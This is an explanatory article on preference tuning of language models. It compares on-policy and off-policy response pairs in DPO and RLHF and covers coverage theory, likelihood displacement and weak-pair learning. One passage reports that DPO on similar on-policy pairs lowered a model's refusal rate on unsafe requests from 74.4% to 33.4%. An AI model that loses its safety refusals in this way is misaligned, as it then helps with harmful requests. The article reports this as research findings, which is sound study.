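# On-Policy and Off-Policy Preference Data, and What Alignment Tuning Changes in a Language Model

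## Preference tuning and where its response pairs come from

During pretraining, a developer trains a large language model on a vast body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gives high probability to whatever token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it is an erratic assistant. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both.

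Developers usually fix this in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they give the model prompts with good responses and train it to imitate them. Training minimizes a loss, which is the negative log-probability that the model gives to each example response, averaged over the dataset. The second stage, preference tuning, uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected. Pairs are useful because it is far easier for people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. Both answers to a math problem may be wrong, and a model can still learn something from the less wrong one.

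### From preferences to a loss

Training needs some link between "this answer is better" and a number. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

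The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The older way of using this formula is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that the recorded preferences come out as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. Then they let the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. The objective has two parts:

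maximize the average of r(x, y), minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning (hence "on-policy"), and π(y|x) is the probability it assigns to response y given prompt x. The average is over responses that π generates. The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model.

KL(π ‖ π₀) is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It equals the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), again over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the reference model splits evenly between two possible answers and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 using natural logarithms. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Developers include this penalty because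 the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without it the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers could drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their argument takes three steps. The objective above has an exact solution, an ideal model π* that reweights the reference model by reward:

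π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice. But the equation also runs backwards, so that the reward can be written in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Now put this into Bradley-Terry. Only the difference between two rewards counts there, both responses share the same prompt, and so the troublesome Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), with y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

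loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Each inner term is a log-ratio. It is positive if the response has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less likely. Before training, both terms are zero, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training goes as hoped, so that the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 (about seven times as likely as before) and the rejected one has −3 (about a twentieth as likely). The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 give the same margin, 0.1 × (−5 + 10) = 0.5, and the same loss, even though the chosen response is now about 150 times *less* likely than at the start and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject that the loss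 depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. It can therefore improve while both responses become less likely, an effect that researchers call likelihood displacement.

The lost probability must shift to other responses, and the pair doesn't determine which ones. DPO also scales each pair's update by how badly the model currently ranks the two responses. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, falls to about 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, and approaches zero as the margin between the two responses grows.

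### Who wrote the responses

The DPO loss uses only the probabilities that π and π₀ assign to the two responses in a pair. A model can assign a probability to any text, whether its own output or a Reddit comment, so the responses can come from any source.

In an on-policy pair, both responses are sampled from the model being trained or from a recent checkpoint (a saved version of the model). In an off-policy pair, both responses come from other models or from people. In a mixed-source pair, the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources. Most commonly, the chosen response comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from the model being trained. The last two categories overlap slightly, because the responses in an off-policy pair can come from two different outside models.

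In practice, preference data can be more or less on-policy. The most strictly on-policy arrangement is online DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a loop. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a pair. The DPO loss then updates the model, and the next step starts with new responses.

Iterative DPO generates new responses once per round. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which the current model answers a batch of prompts at the start of each round, a separately trained preference model picks the best and worst answers, and ordinary DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. By the end of the round, the model has drifted from the version that generated the data. A footnote in *Coverage Improvement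 and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) therefore classifies such methods as only partially online.

Sampling responses only from the starting model, and not again during training, takes less compute. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on AI research agents, had its SFT model attempt each task several times and paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering.

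Text from other models is further off-policy, and text from people is the furthest. For example, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset draws on more than 385,000 Reddit posts and comments, all written by people, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

Terminology varies between papers. *OffSeeker* calls the recipe of sampling both responses from the SFT model offline, while Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, call it on-policy. A dataset can be both, because "offline" describes when the data was collected and "on-policy" describes who wrote it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "offline" for any preference dataset that exists before training, and explicitly allows for one that the SFT model wrote.

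The term "on-policy" is used more loosely in preference tuning than in reinforcement learning, where it means that the latest version of the policy generated the data for an update. Lambert says that in preference tuning it covers data from the current family of models. Li and Khashabi acknowledge in a footnote that writers who use the term more strictly would count samples from the SFT model as off-policy.

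*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that read images, defines the term even more broadly, counting a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability ε, whoever wrote it. This definition has some merit, because what matters might be whether the model could plausibly have produced the text. But it is awkward to use as a test. A 200-token response in which each token had a probability of 1/2 has a total probability of about 10^(−60), so any fixed threshold would have to be extremely small or else exclude most of what the model writes.

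The original DPO procedure starts by sampling both responses from the reference model, although DPO is now known as an off-policy method and Li and Khashabi use it as their standard example of one. Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice, people would rather reuse public datasets. They were already concerned about the source of the responses, so when the model that generated a dataset isn't available, they recommend first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen responses to make the reference model more like the model that generated them.

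### Who judged them

Each pair also needs a judge, which can be different from the writer. People may rank two machine-written answers, or a large model may rank two answers from a small one. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats data generation and preference labeling as separate ingredients. In one of its recipes, the target model writes several responses and a reward model picks the best and worst. In another, every response from OpenAI's GPT-4o counts as chosen and every response from the target model counts as rejected, without any comparison of the texts. If models trained on the two sets of pairs behave differently, the cause could be the new writer or the lack of a judge. Wang and colleagues therefore add a version in which GPT-4o still contributes responses but the reward model decides which one wins.

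Li and Khashabi similarly hold the judge fixed by scoring on-policy and off-policy responses with the same reward model. They also use the same training algorithm for both. Many comparisons in this literature are less careful, so an effect attributed to on-policy data may partly come from a better judge.

Three public datasets supply the pairs, or at least the prompts, for much of the research.

| Dataset | Writers of the responses | Judges | Approximate size |
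|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Anthropic's own models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, at successive stages of training | Crowdworkers | 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 17 models from several developers, four per prompt | GPT-4 | 340,000 pairs from 64,000 prompts |
| SafeRLHF (2024) | Three Alpaca models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Human annotators with AI assistance | 167,000 pairs from 45,000 prompts |

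HH-RLHF comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) and has three batches. An early model wrote the responses in the first batch. For the second, the same kind of model wrote several candidates (most often 16), and an early preference model selected among them. For the third, crowdworkers talked to models that Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. This made the data close to on-policy for Anthropic, in the softer sense.

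In the harmlessness part of the data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of two replies, so anyone training a harmless model must treat the picked reply as the rejected one. The conversation also continued from the more harmful reply, which Bai and colleagues later thought had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

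UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest of the three. For each prompt, the researchers drew four models at random and had GPT-4 score all four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Trainers turn such scores into pairs by, for instance, pairing the top answer with a random lower-scoring one. The pool deliberately includes models of different sizes from the same series, so that similar styles would appear in both good and bad answers and be a weaker clue to quality. It is hard to know how well this worked, because GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models that generated answers, and Lambert notes that models like it tend to favor long answers and answers that resemble their own.

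For SafeRLHF, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, fine-tuned Llama base models on Alpaca, a public instruction set, and collected answers to prompts covering 19 kinds of harm. Wang and colleagues list a 70-billion-parameter model among those that wrote responses, but Ji and colleagues say it wrote prompts and the smaller models wrote the responses. More than 28 human annotators worked with an AI assistant, which *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) identifies as GPT-4. They judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a reply that explains a crime clearly can be preferred for helpfulness but rejected for harmlessness.

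Whether any of these datasets is on-policy or off-policy depends on the model being trained. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) reports two experiments that differ in this way. One trains Qwen3-8B-Base on HH-RLHF, which is plainly off-policy because the model appeared years after the dataset. The other trains Alpaca-7B on a 10,000-sample version of SafeRLHF, whose responses came from Alpaca models. This is much closer to training a model on its own responses.

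The leading companies publish less about their preference tuning. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI-labeled preferences about as good as human ones, while frontier labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The evidence on the source of response pairs therefore comes mostly from small open models and the public datasets above.

### How experiments measure the result

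Many experiments measure general quality with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction, and GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers. The raw score is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer.

Length distorts this score badly. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be either concise or detailed, and its score against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model answered, how much the two answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the model would have scored with answers as long as the baseline's. With this correction, scores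 in the same test ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction adjusts for length but not for other surface features, such as frequent use of lists. A model tuned on UltraFeedback also learns from GPT-4's preferences, and a model closely related to GPT-4 then grades it, so a high win rate may partly reflect preferences that the grader shares with GPT-4.

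The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. How a harmful answer is defined and counted varies. Wang and colleagues take prompts from AdvBench, ask GPT-4o to rate each response from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), and count only a 5 as a successful attack, so a response rated 4 counts as safe. They compute the rate from 100 responses, so a measured 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Small differences between methods are therefore mostly uninformative.

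KL divergence is part of the training objective and also measures how far tuning has moved a model overall. Bai and colleagues found that during much of their reinforcement learning, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, so each further gain of the same size required a larger increase in divergence. KL divergence doesn't show what kind of change took place. A model that now opens every answer with a cheerful greeting could be as far from its starting point as one that now refuses to help with burglary.

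### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether the source of the pairs matters. Li and Khashabi cite some studies that find on-policy data clearly beats off-policy data, and others that find a minimal advantage or even a loss. Developers of recent open models are also split. The developers of Tülu 3, released in late 2024, deliberately included responses from the model they were tuning. About a year later, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 teams took every chosen response from one outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and every rejected response from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. They expected the contrast between the two responses to matter more than which model wrote them.

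The other disagreement is about how deeply preference tuning changes a model. It might alter little beyond wording and format, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, or it might reshape the model's internal processing and even the values its answers express. If tuning mainly transfers style, then training on a stronger model's responses teaches that model's style and perhaps not much else, and a model that trains on its own responses has little foreign style to pick up. If tuning can shift values, the source of the responses matters more, and so does the choice of judge.

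## The case for pairs sampled from the model being trained

Supporters of on-policy data argue that a preference judgment between two responses may do little to change what a model writes if it would never write either of them. On this view, a stronger model's responses can be worse training data than the model's own, even when they are better responses. When pairs are sampled from the model being trained, the judge compares responses that reflect the model's actual habits, including the bad ones. If developers keep sampling during training, the judge also sees habits that training has just introduced.

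### Coverage

This argument is based on coverage, which is how well the training responses represent what the trained model, or the ideal one, would say. Theorists measure it by dividing the probability that the model of interest gives a response by the probability that the source of the data gives it. If the ideal model would write a response half the time and the source writes it once in a thousand samples, the ratio is 500, and a small dataset probably won't contain that response.

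Suppose someone asks whether they can drink alcohol with a certain painkiller, and a model has four possible answers. The dataset compares only two of them, a clear answer and a vague one, and judges prefer the clear one 75% of the time. Let β be 1. (Developers usually choose something between 0.01 and 0.1, but 1 keeps the numbers readable.) The two answers start out equally likely, so the DPO loss is lowest when the clear answer is exactly three times as likely as the vague one. Many different models satisfy that condition:

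| Answer | Before training | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (in the data) | 40% | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Vague (in the data) | 40% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Expert (not in the data) | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Dangerous (not in the data) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

All three outcomes have the lowest possible average loss, about 0.56, so training on this dataset does not penalize a model for giving the dangerous answer 70% of the time.

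RLHF is partly protected here because its KL penalty applies to whatever the model currently writes. The divergence from the starting model is about 0.10 in outcome 1 and 1.11 in outcome 3. DPO inherits the penalty in theory, but its derivation works only if the model's log-ratios match the true rewards for every response, including those nobody compared.

On-policy sampling offers another protection. If developers draw two new answers from the model in outcome 3, there is a 42% chance that exactly one is the dangerous answer. When that happens, the judge rejects the dangerous answer, and the next update makes it less likely.

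### From intuition to evidence

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved this intuition in *The Importance of Online Data*. They showed that offline DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the ratio stays below some limit C for every response and every model that training could produce. Without it, DPO can closely fit the true rewards on the responses in the data and still produce a model with infinite KL divergence from the reference model. RLHF needs only local coverage, where the limit applies to models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, RLHF keeps the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model below 2R/β.

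A language model gives every response some probability, so C is finite, but it can be so large that the guarantee is useless.

Song and colleagues also tested the idea with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which trains on the same fixed pairs as DPO but adds a KL penalty computed from fresh, unlabeled samples. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. For Llama 3 8B Instruct tuned on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate was 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. The pairs and their labels were identical, so the gain must come from limiting drift. But limiting drift explains only part of the advantage of online training, since HyPO still did worse than full online reinforcement learning on summarization.

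A model can also generalize to responses outside its data. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the training pairs covered 50 of the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among those 50. When the responses had no features in common, DPO raised the probability of unseen responses that could be arbitrarily bad. Real responses have many features in common, so a gap in coverage can cause failure but won't necessarily do so.

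Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh samples help. They kept the training algorithm fixed and varied the number of responses it collected before sampling again from 64 to 256, while using 64 responses for each update. With the larger batches, later updates used responses from an out-of-date version of the model.

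The first experiments gave models artificial goals involving length. When the goal was the shortest possible response, which the starting model rarely wrote, fresher samples led to better results. The advantage was larger when the preference data was also very unlike the starting model's responses. But when the goal was a response of about 203 tokens, the average in the dataset, freshness made little difference. Fresher samples also did better in a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and more realistic preferences from the AlpacaFarm benchmark.

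A model's own samples help most when it rarely writes good responses, because it can improve in steps. When shorter responses are preferred, for example, slightly shorter ones win, the model starts writing shorter ones, and the next batch contains some that are shorter again. The on-policy runs didn't need extra human judgments, because a reward model trained on the original preferences scored the new samples.

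Tajwar and colleagues also studied the "negative gradient", the part of an update that pushes down the rejected response. DPO, which uses a negative gradient, improved models more than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. On-policy DPO, which combines the negative gradient with on-policy sampling, beat both offline DPO and standard reinforcement learning on the length tasks where the goal was far from the starting model. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) adds that the negative gradient mainly helps late in training and on unfamiliar inputs.

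### A test of the coverage explanation

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind made the most careful of the early comparisons in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the same loss, IPO, to train on either a fixed dataset (offline) or new samples from the current model (online). IPO is a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target.

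An 11-billion-parameter preference model was used in place of human judges. It labeled the fixed dataset directly, while the online runs used a smaller preference model trained on those labels, so the online runs had, if anything, the worse judge. The researchers also tried many settings for the offline runs but used only one group of settings for the online runs. Online training still reached higher peak performance on all four tasks, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Its lead was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on harmlessness and chatbot conversations. The comparison did not equalize compute, and online training uses more.

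Tang and colleagues then tested whether coverage explained the gap. They saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it, and trained a new model on it offline. This model saw the same responses and labels, so if coverage were the whole explanation, it should have matched the online run. It did little better than ordinary offline training on every task except the chatbot data. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that samples can be slightly, but not badly, out of date.

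Better responses didn't close the gap either. When the final online model wrote both responses in each pair, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model, even though the new responses were far better than the originals. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better. A preference judgment seems most useful when it concerns a response the model is currently likely to write.

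This conclusion has limits. With a simpler loss that only trains the model to imitate the winning response, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The disadvantage of shuffled data also shrank on two of three tasks as the models grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The disadvantage of ordinary offline training shrank more slowly.

### The coverage improvement theorem

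*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* treats coverage as changing during training. If the first batch of pairs is large enough to move the model some way toward the ideal one, the improved model generates more of the responses that distinguish good models from ideal ones. Its next batch is therefore more informative than the first and improves the model further, and the process repeats.

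The theorem requires strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the judge must apply the true preferences. Each response has a fixed list of numerical features, and training adjusts only the weights on these features, one per feature. Some choice of weights must reproduce the ideal model exactly, and the ideal model's responses must vary along every feature. Coverage must also improve in a reasonably regular way as the weights approach the ideal ones. A real language model changes its internal features as it trains, so the theorem describes a simplified version of DPO training.

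Let R be the greatest possible distance between the starting weights and the ideal ones, and ε the error that remains acceptable at the end. C now measures how much more the features vary among the ideal model's responses than among those of a poorly placed model within that distance. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of pairs needed in the worst case is:

offline, with all pairs from the starting model: C / ε²

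on-policy, with new pairs each round: the larger of C and R² / ε²

If C is 1,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.01, this gives 10 million pairs offline and 250,000 on-policy. Poor coverage multiplies the number of offline pairs needed for every gain in precision, whereas in on-policy training it mostly adds to the number needed at the start. Both methods need that initial data, because a first batch much smaller than C contains too little information to get the process going.

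The theorem is weaker support for using a model's own samples than it may appear. Its offline learner uses only pairs from the starting model. If another model wrote the dataset, that model's coverage replaces C, so an outside source that often writes near-ideal responses could be a better starting point. The paper also proposes a hybrid method that draws half its samples from the current model and half from a fixed, specially designed distribution. In theory, this method needs only two rounds and avoids the dependence on C. The theorem also does not explain why Tang and colleagues' shuffled data failed, because that data came from the whole course of an online run, not just from the starting model.

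*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also reports a summarization experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. One run collected new samples in each of five rounds, while another made five passes over the first round's samples. The same reward model labeled both sets. The run with new samples improved quickly, while the other leveled off early and got worse after the first pass. Because the starting model generated the fixed data, the experiment compares new samples with older ones from an earlier version of the same model.

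Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% in a chat test. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 45.4%, while three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%. However, the off-policy model scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, with 57.2% compared with 55.5% for the on-policy model.

More rounds aren't always better, either. REBEL, a related method that measures change from the previous round's model instead of the original, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The paper's theory predicts this decline because each round adds the same reward again, until the model concentrates on a few responses.

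### Where the lost probability goes

DPO can also go wrong on responses that are in the data by making the chosen response less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the chosen responses in the original dataset became less likely in every kind of run, with the largest drop in offline runs. Tajwar and colleagues saw the effect in a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, but not in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, where the chosen responses became more likely. They suspect that the larger model had enough capacity to separate the responses, which also differed more in meaning.

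One cause is the way a model turns scores into probabilities. At each position, the model gives every possible next word a score, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. When training pushes down one word, the gradient raises the score of every other word in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of those words gets the biggest boost.

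Suppose a model gives four possible next words the probabilities in the first row below. The other rows show the probabilities after one large training step against a single word.

| | Word A | Word B | Word C | Word D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| After a push against D | 71% | 21% | 7% | 1% |
| After a push against A | 45% | 36% | 12% | 6% |

Pushing down the unlikely word D frees about four percentage points of probability, but A gains eleven. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which may be good words. Pushing down A spreads its lost probability over all the alternatives. Rejected responses from another writer tend to contain more words like D, while those from the model contain more words like A.

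This is the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland described in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes DPO as taking probability away from all responses "except the most confident one". If the chosen and rejected responses have the same opening, the upward push on the chosen response cancels this side effect at the point where they split. After that point the texts differ, so the upward and downward pushes act on different sets of next-word probabilities.

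*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the squeezing effect to explain why on-policy DPO often does better, and it tests a substitute that takes less compute. Before DPO, the model also trains on the rejected responses, which raises their probability. Other responses then lose probability more slowly during DPO, which suggests that the probability the model gives a text matters more than who wrote it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers another possible remedy that doesn't change the data. It traces squeezing to updates along directions in which the loss curves steeply, and reduces it with an optimizer that avoids regions of high curvature.

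Similarity between the two responses also causes displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

The explanation is geometric. A model represents each word as a vector, and a word's score depends on how well its vector lines up with the model's internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one. In a simplified example, vectors have two coordinates, for how negative and how plain a word is, with the chosen word "No" at (1, 1), the rejected word "Never" at (1.2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). Adding the difference, (−0.2, 1), to the state raises the score of "No" by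 0.8 but the score of "Yes" by 1.2. The subtraction nearly cancels the negativity that "No" and "Never" share, and the resulting update favors plain words that aren't negative, so "Yes" gains more than "No".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues developed a similarity score based on the model's internal representations of the two responses in a pair. When they trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

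This finding complicates the case for on-policy data, because two samples from one model are often alike. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Human-labeled pairs written by a varied set of other models caused no such drop. Keeping only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest similarity scores also prevented the drop.

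The researchers sampled their pairs only once, before training. Repeated sampling would have shown the judge harmful answers as soon as they became common, so the result is mainly evidence against using a single round of on-policy data. Still, different kinds of pairs reduce the two causes of displacement. Squeezing is milder when the model might well have written the rejected response, and the similarity problem is milder when the two responses differ clearly.

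### Separating the source from everything else

Comparisons of on-policy and off-policy pairs often change the algorithm, the judge or the quality of the responses as well, which is a fair objection to much of this literature. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *3D-Properties*, where they trained two Baichuan2 models on math problems with all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected responses. For on-policy pairs, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. The off-policy chosen responses were the reference solutions from the MATH dataset, and the off-policy rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two math tests.

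| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | No preference tuning | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results match what supporters of on-policy data would expect. For the larger model, fully off-policy pairs come within a point of fully on-policy pairs, and both mixtures do worse. The on-policy lead is weak evidence, because one of the tests had 2,000 problems, which alone gives a margin of error of about two points. The design also can't isolate the effect of where the pairs came from, because GPT-4 compared the on-policy solutions with each other, while the off-policy labels depended only on a solution's source. The reference solutions also differ from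 the models' own in quality and style.

Yan and colleagues explain the results with a gradient argument. In terms of raw probabilities, the push on the rejected response is larger than the push on the chosen one by a factor of π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x). If the chosen response is 100 times as likely, the rejected one gets 100 times the push, and training mostly suppresses the rejected response. On-policy rejected responses take longer to reach that stage because they start out more likely. But the imbalance depends on measuring the push in raw probabilities. The DPO loss uses log-probabilities, for which the two pushes are always equal and opposite. The squeezing effect is probably a better explanation of the damage.

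Other studies controlled for more:

| Comparison | Same loss? | Same judge? | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajwar and colleagues, batch sizes | Yes | Yes | Age of the model's own samples |
| Tang and colleagues, online and offline | Yes | No, the offline judge was better | New samples or a fixed dataset |
| Song and colleagues, HyPO and DPO | No, HyPO adds a penalty | Yes | Unjudged new samples for the penalty |
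| *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, summarization | Yes | Yes | New or first-round samples |
| Yan and colleagues, MATH | Yes | No | Writer, quality and style |

These controls answer much of the objection, but they support a narrower claim than people often draw from them. The cleanest comparisons are between a model's fresh samples and its older ones. Even Tang and colleagues' fixed dataset was close to the starting model's own writing, because they had fine-tuned that model on all the responses in the dataset. The evidence is strong that developers should keep sampling as a model changes, but weaker that a model's own responses are better than equally good ones from another writer. Li and Khashabi did vary the writer in their controlled comparison, and found that neither the model's own responses nor the other writer's were better on every kind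 of task.

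## The case that the contrast within a pair matters more than its source

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between a pair's two log-ratios, so perhaps a model learns from the contrast between the two responses, whoever wrote them. If so, a model could learn from two responses it would never write itself. It could even learn from two responses worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other in a useful way.

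Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made this idea precise in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They call the difference in quality between two responses the delta. They propose that in some natural preference pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, so imitating it through SFT doesn't help and may do harm, but preference tuning on the pair still makes the model better than the chosen response.

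### Learning from weak responses

The simplest test used an easily counted stand-in for quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
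| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model toward the number of headings in the examples. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the paired responses and far past both of them, until nearly every word was a heading. This is strong evidence that the difference drove the change. It is also a reason for caution, because the data set no limit on how far the model should move.

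In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to remove every response from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on pairs with the same chosen responses raised it slightly, to 64.5.

The main experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and the prompts behind Tülu 3's preference data. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues instead had Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct write every chosen response and the 1.5B version write every rejected one, and they used no judge to score the responses. They also tried two other pairs of small models.

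| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | GSM8K (math) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 45.8 | 66.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 57.5 | 77.7 | 17.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, the student | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Student + Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Student + Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Student + Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
| Student + Tülu 3's preference data | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

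The cheap pairs worked as well as the expensive ones. But calling the 3B model "weak" somewhat overstates the support for the hypothesis. Its average is close to the student's only because it does very badly on a few tests, such as reading comprehension. It beats the student on seven of the eleven tests, and scores 63.1 to the student's 31.2 on the MATH benchmark. Some of the gain could therefore come from ordinary learning from a better model.

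The pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models are clearer evidence. The 1.5B model scores lower than the student on nine of the eleven tests, but its pairs raised the student's average by 2.1 points and its GSM8K score by 3.8.

Labeling the pairs by model size instead of using a judge seems to have made little difference. When GPT-4o compared the 3B and 1.5B responses, it agreed with the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9.

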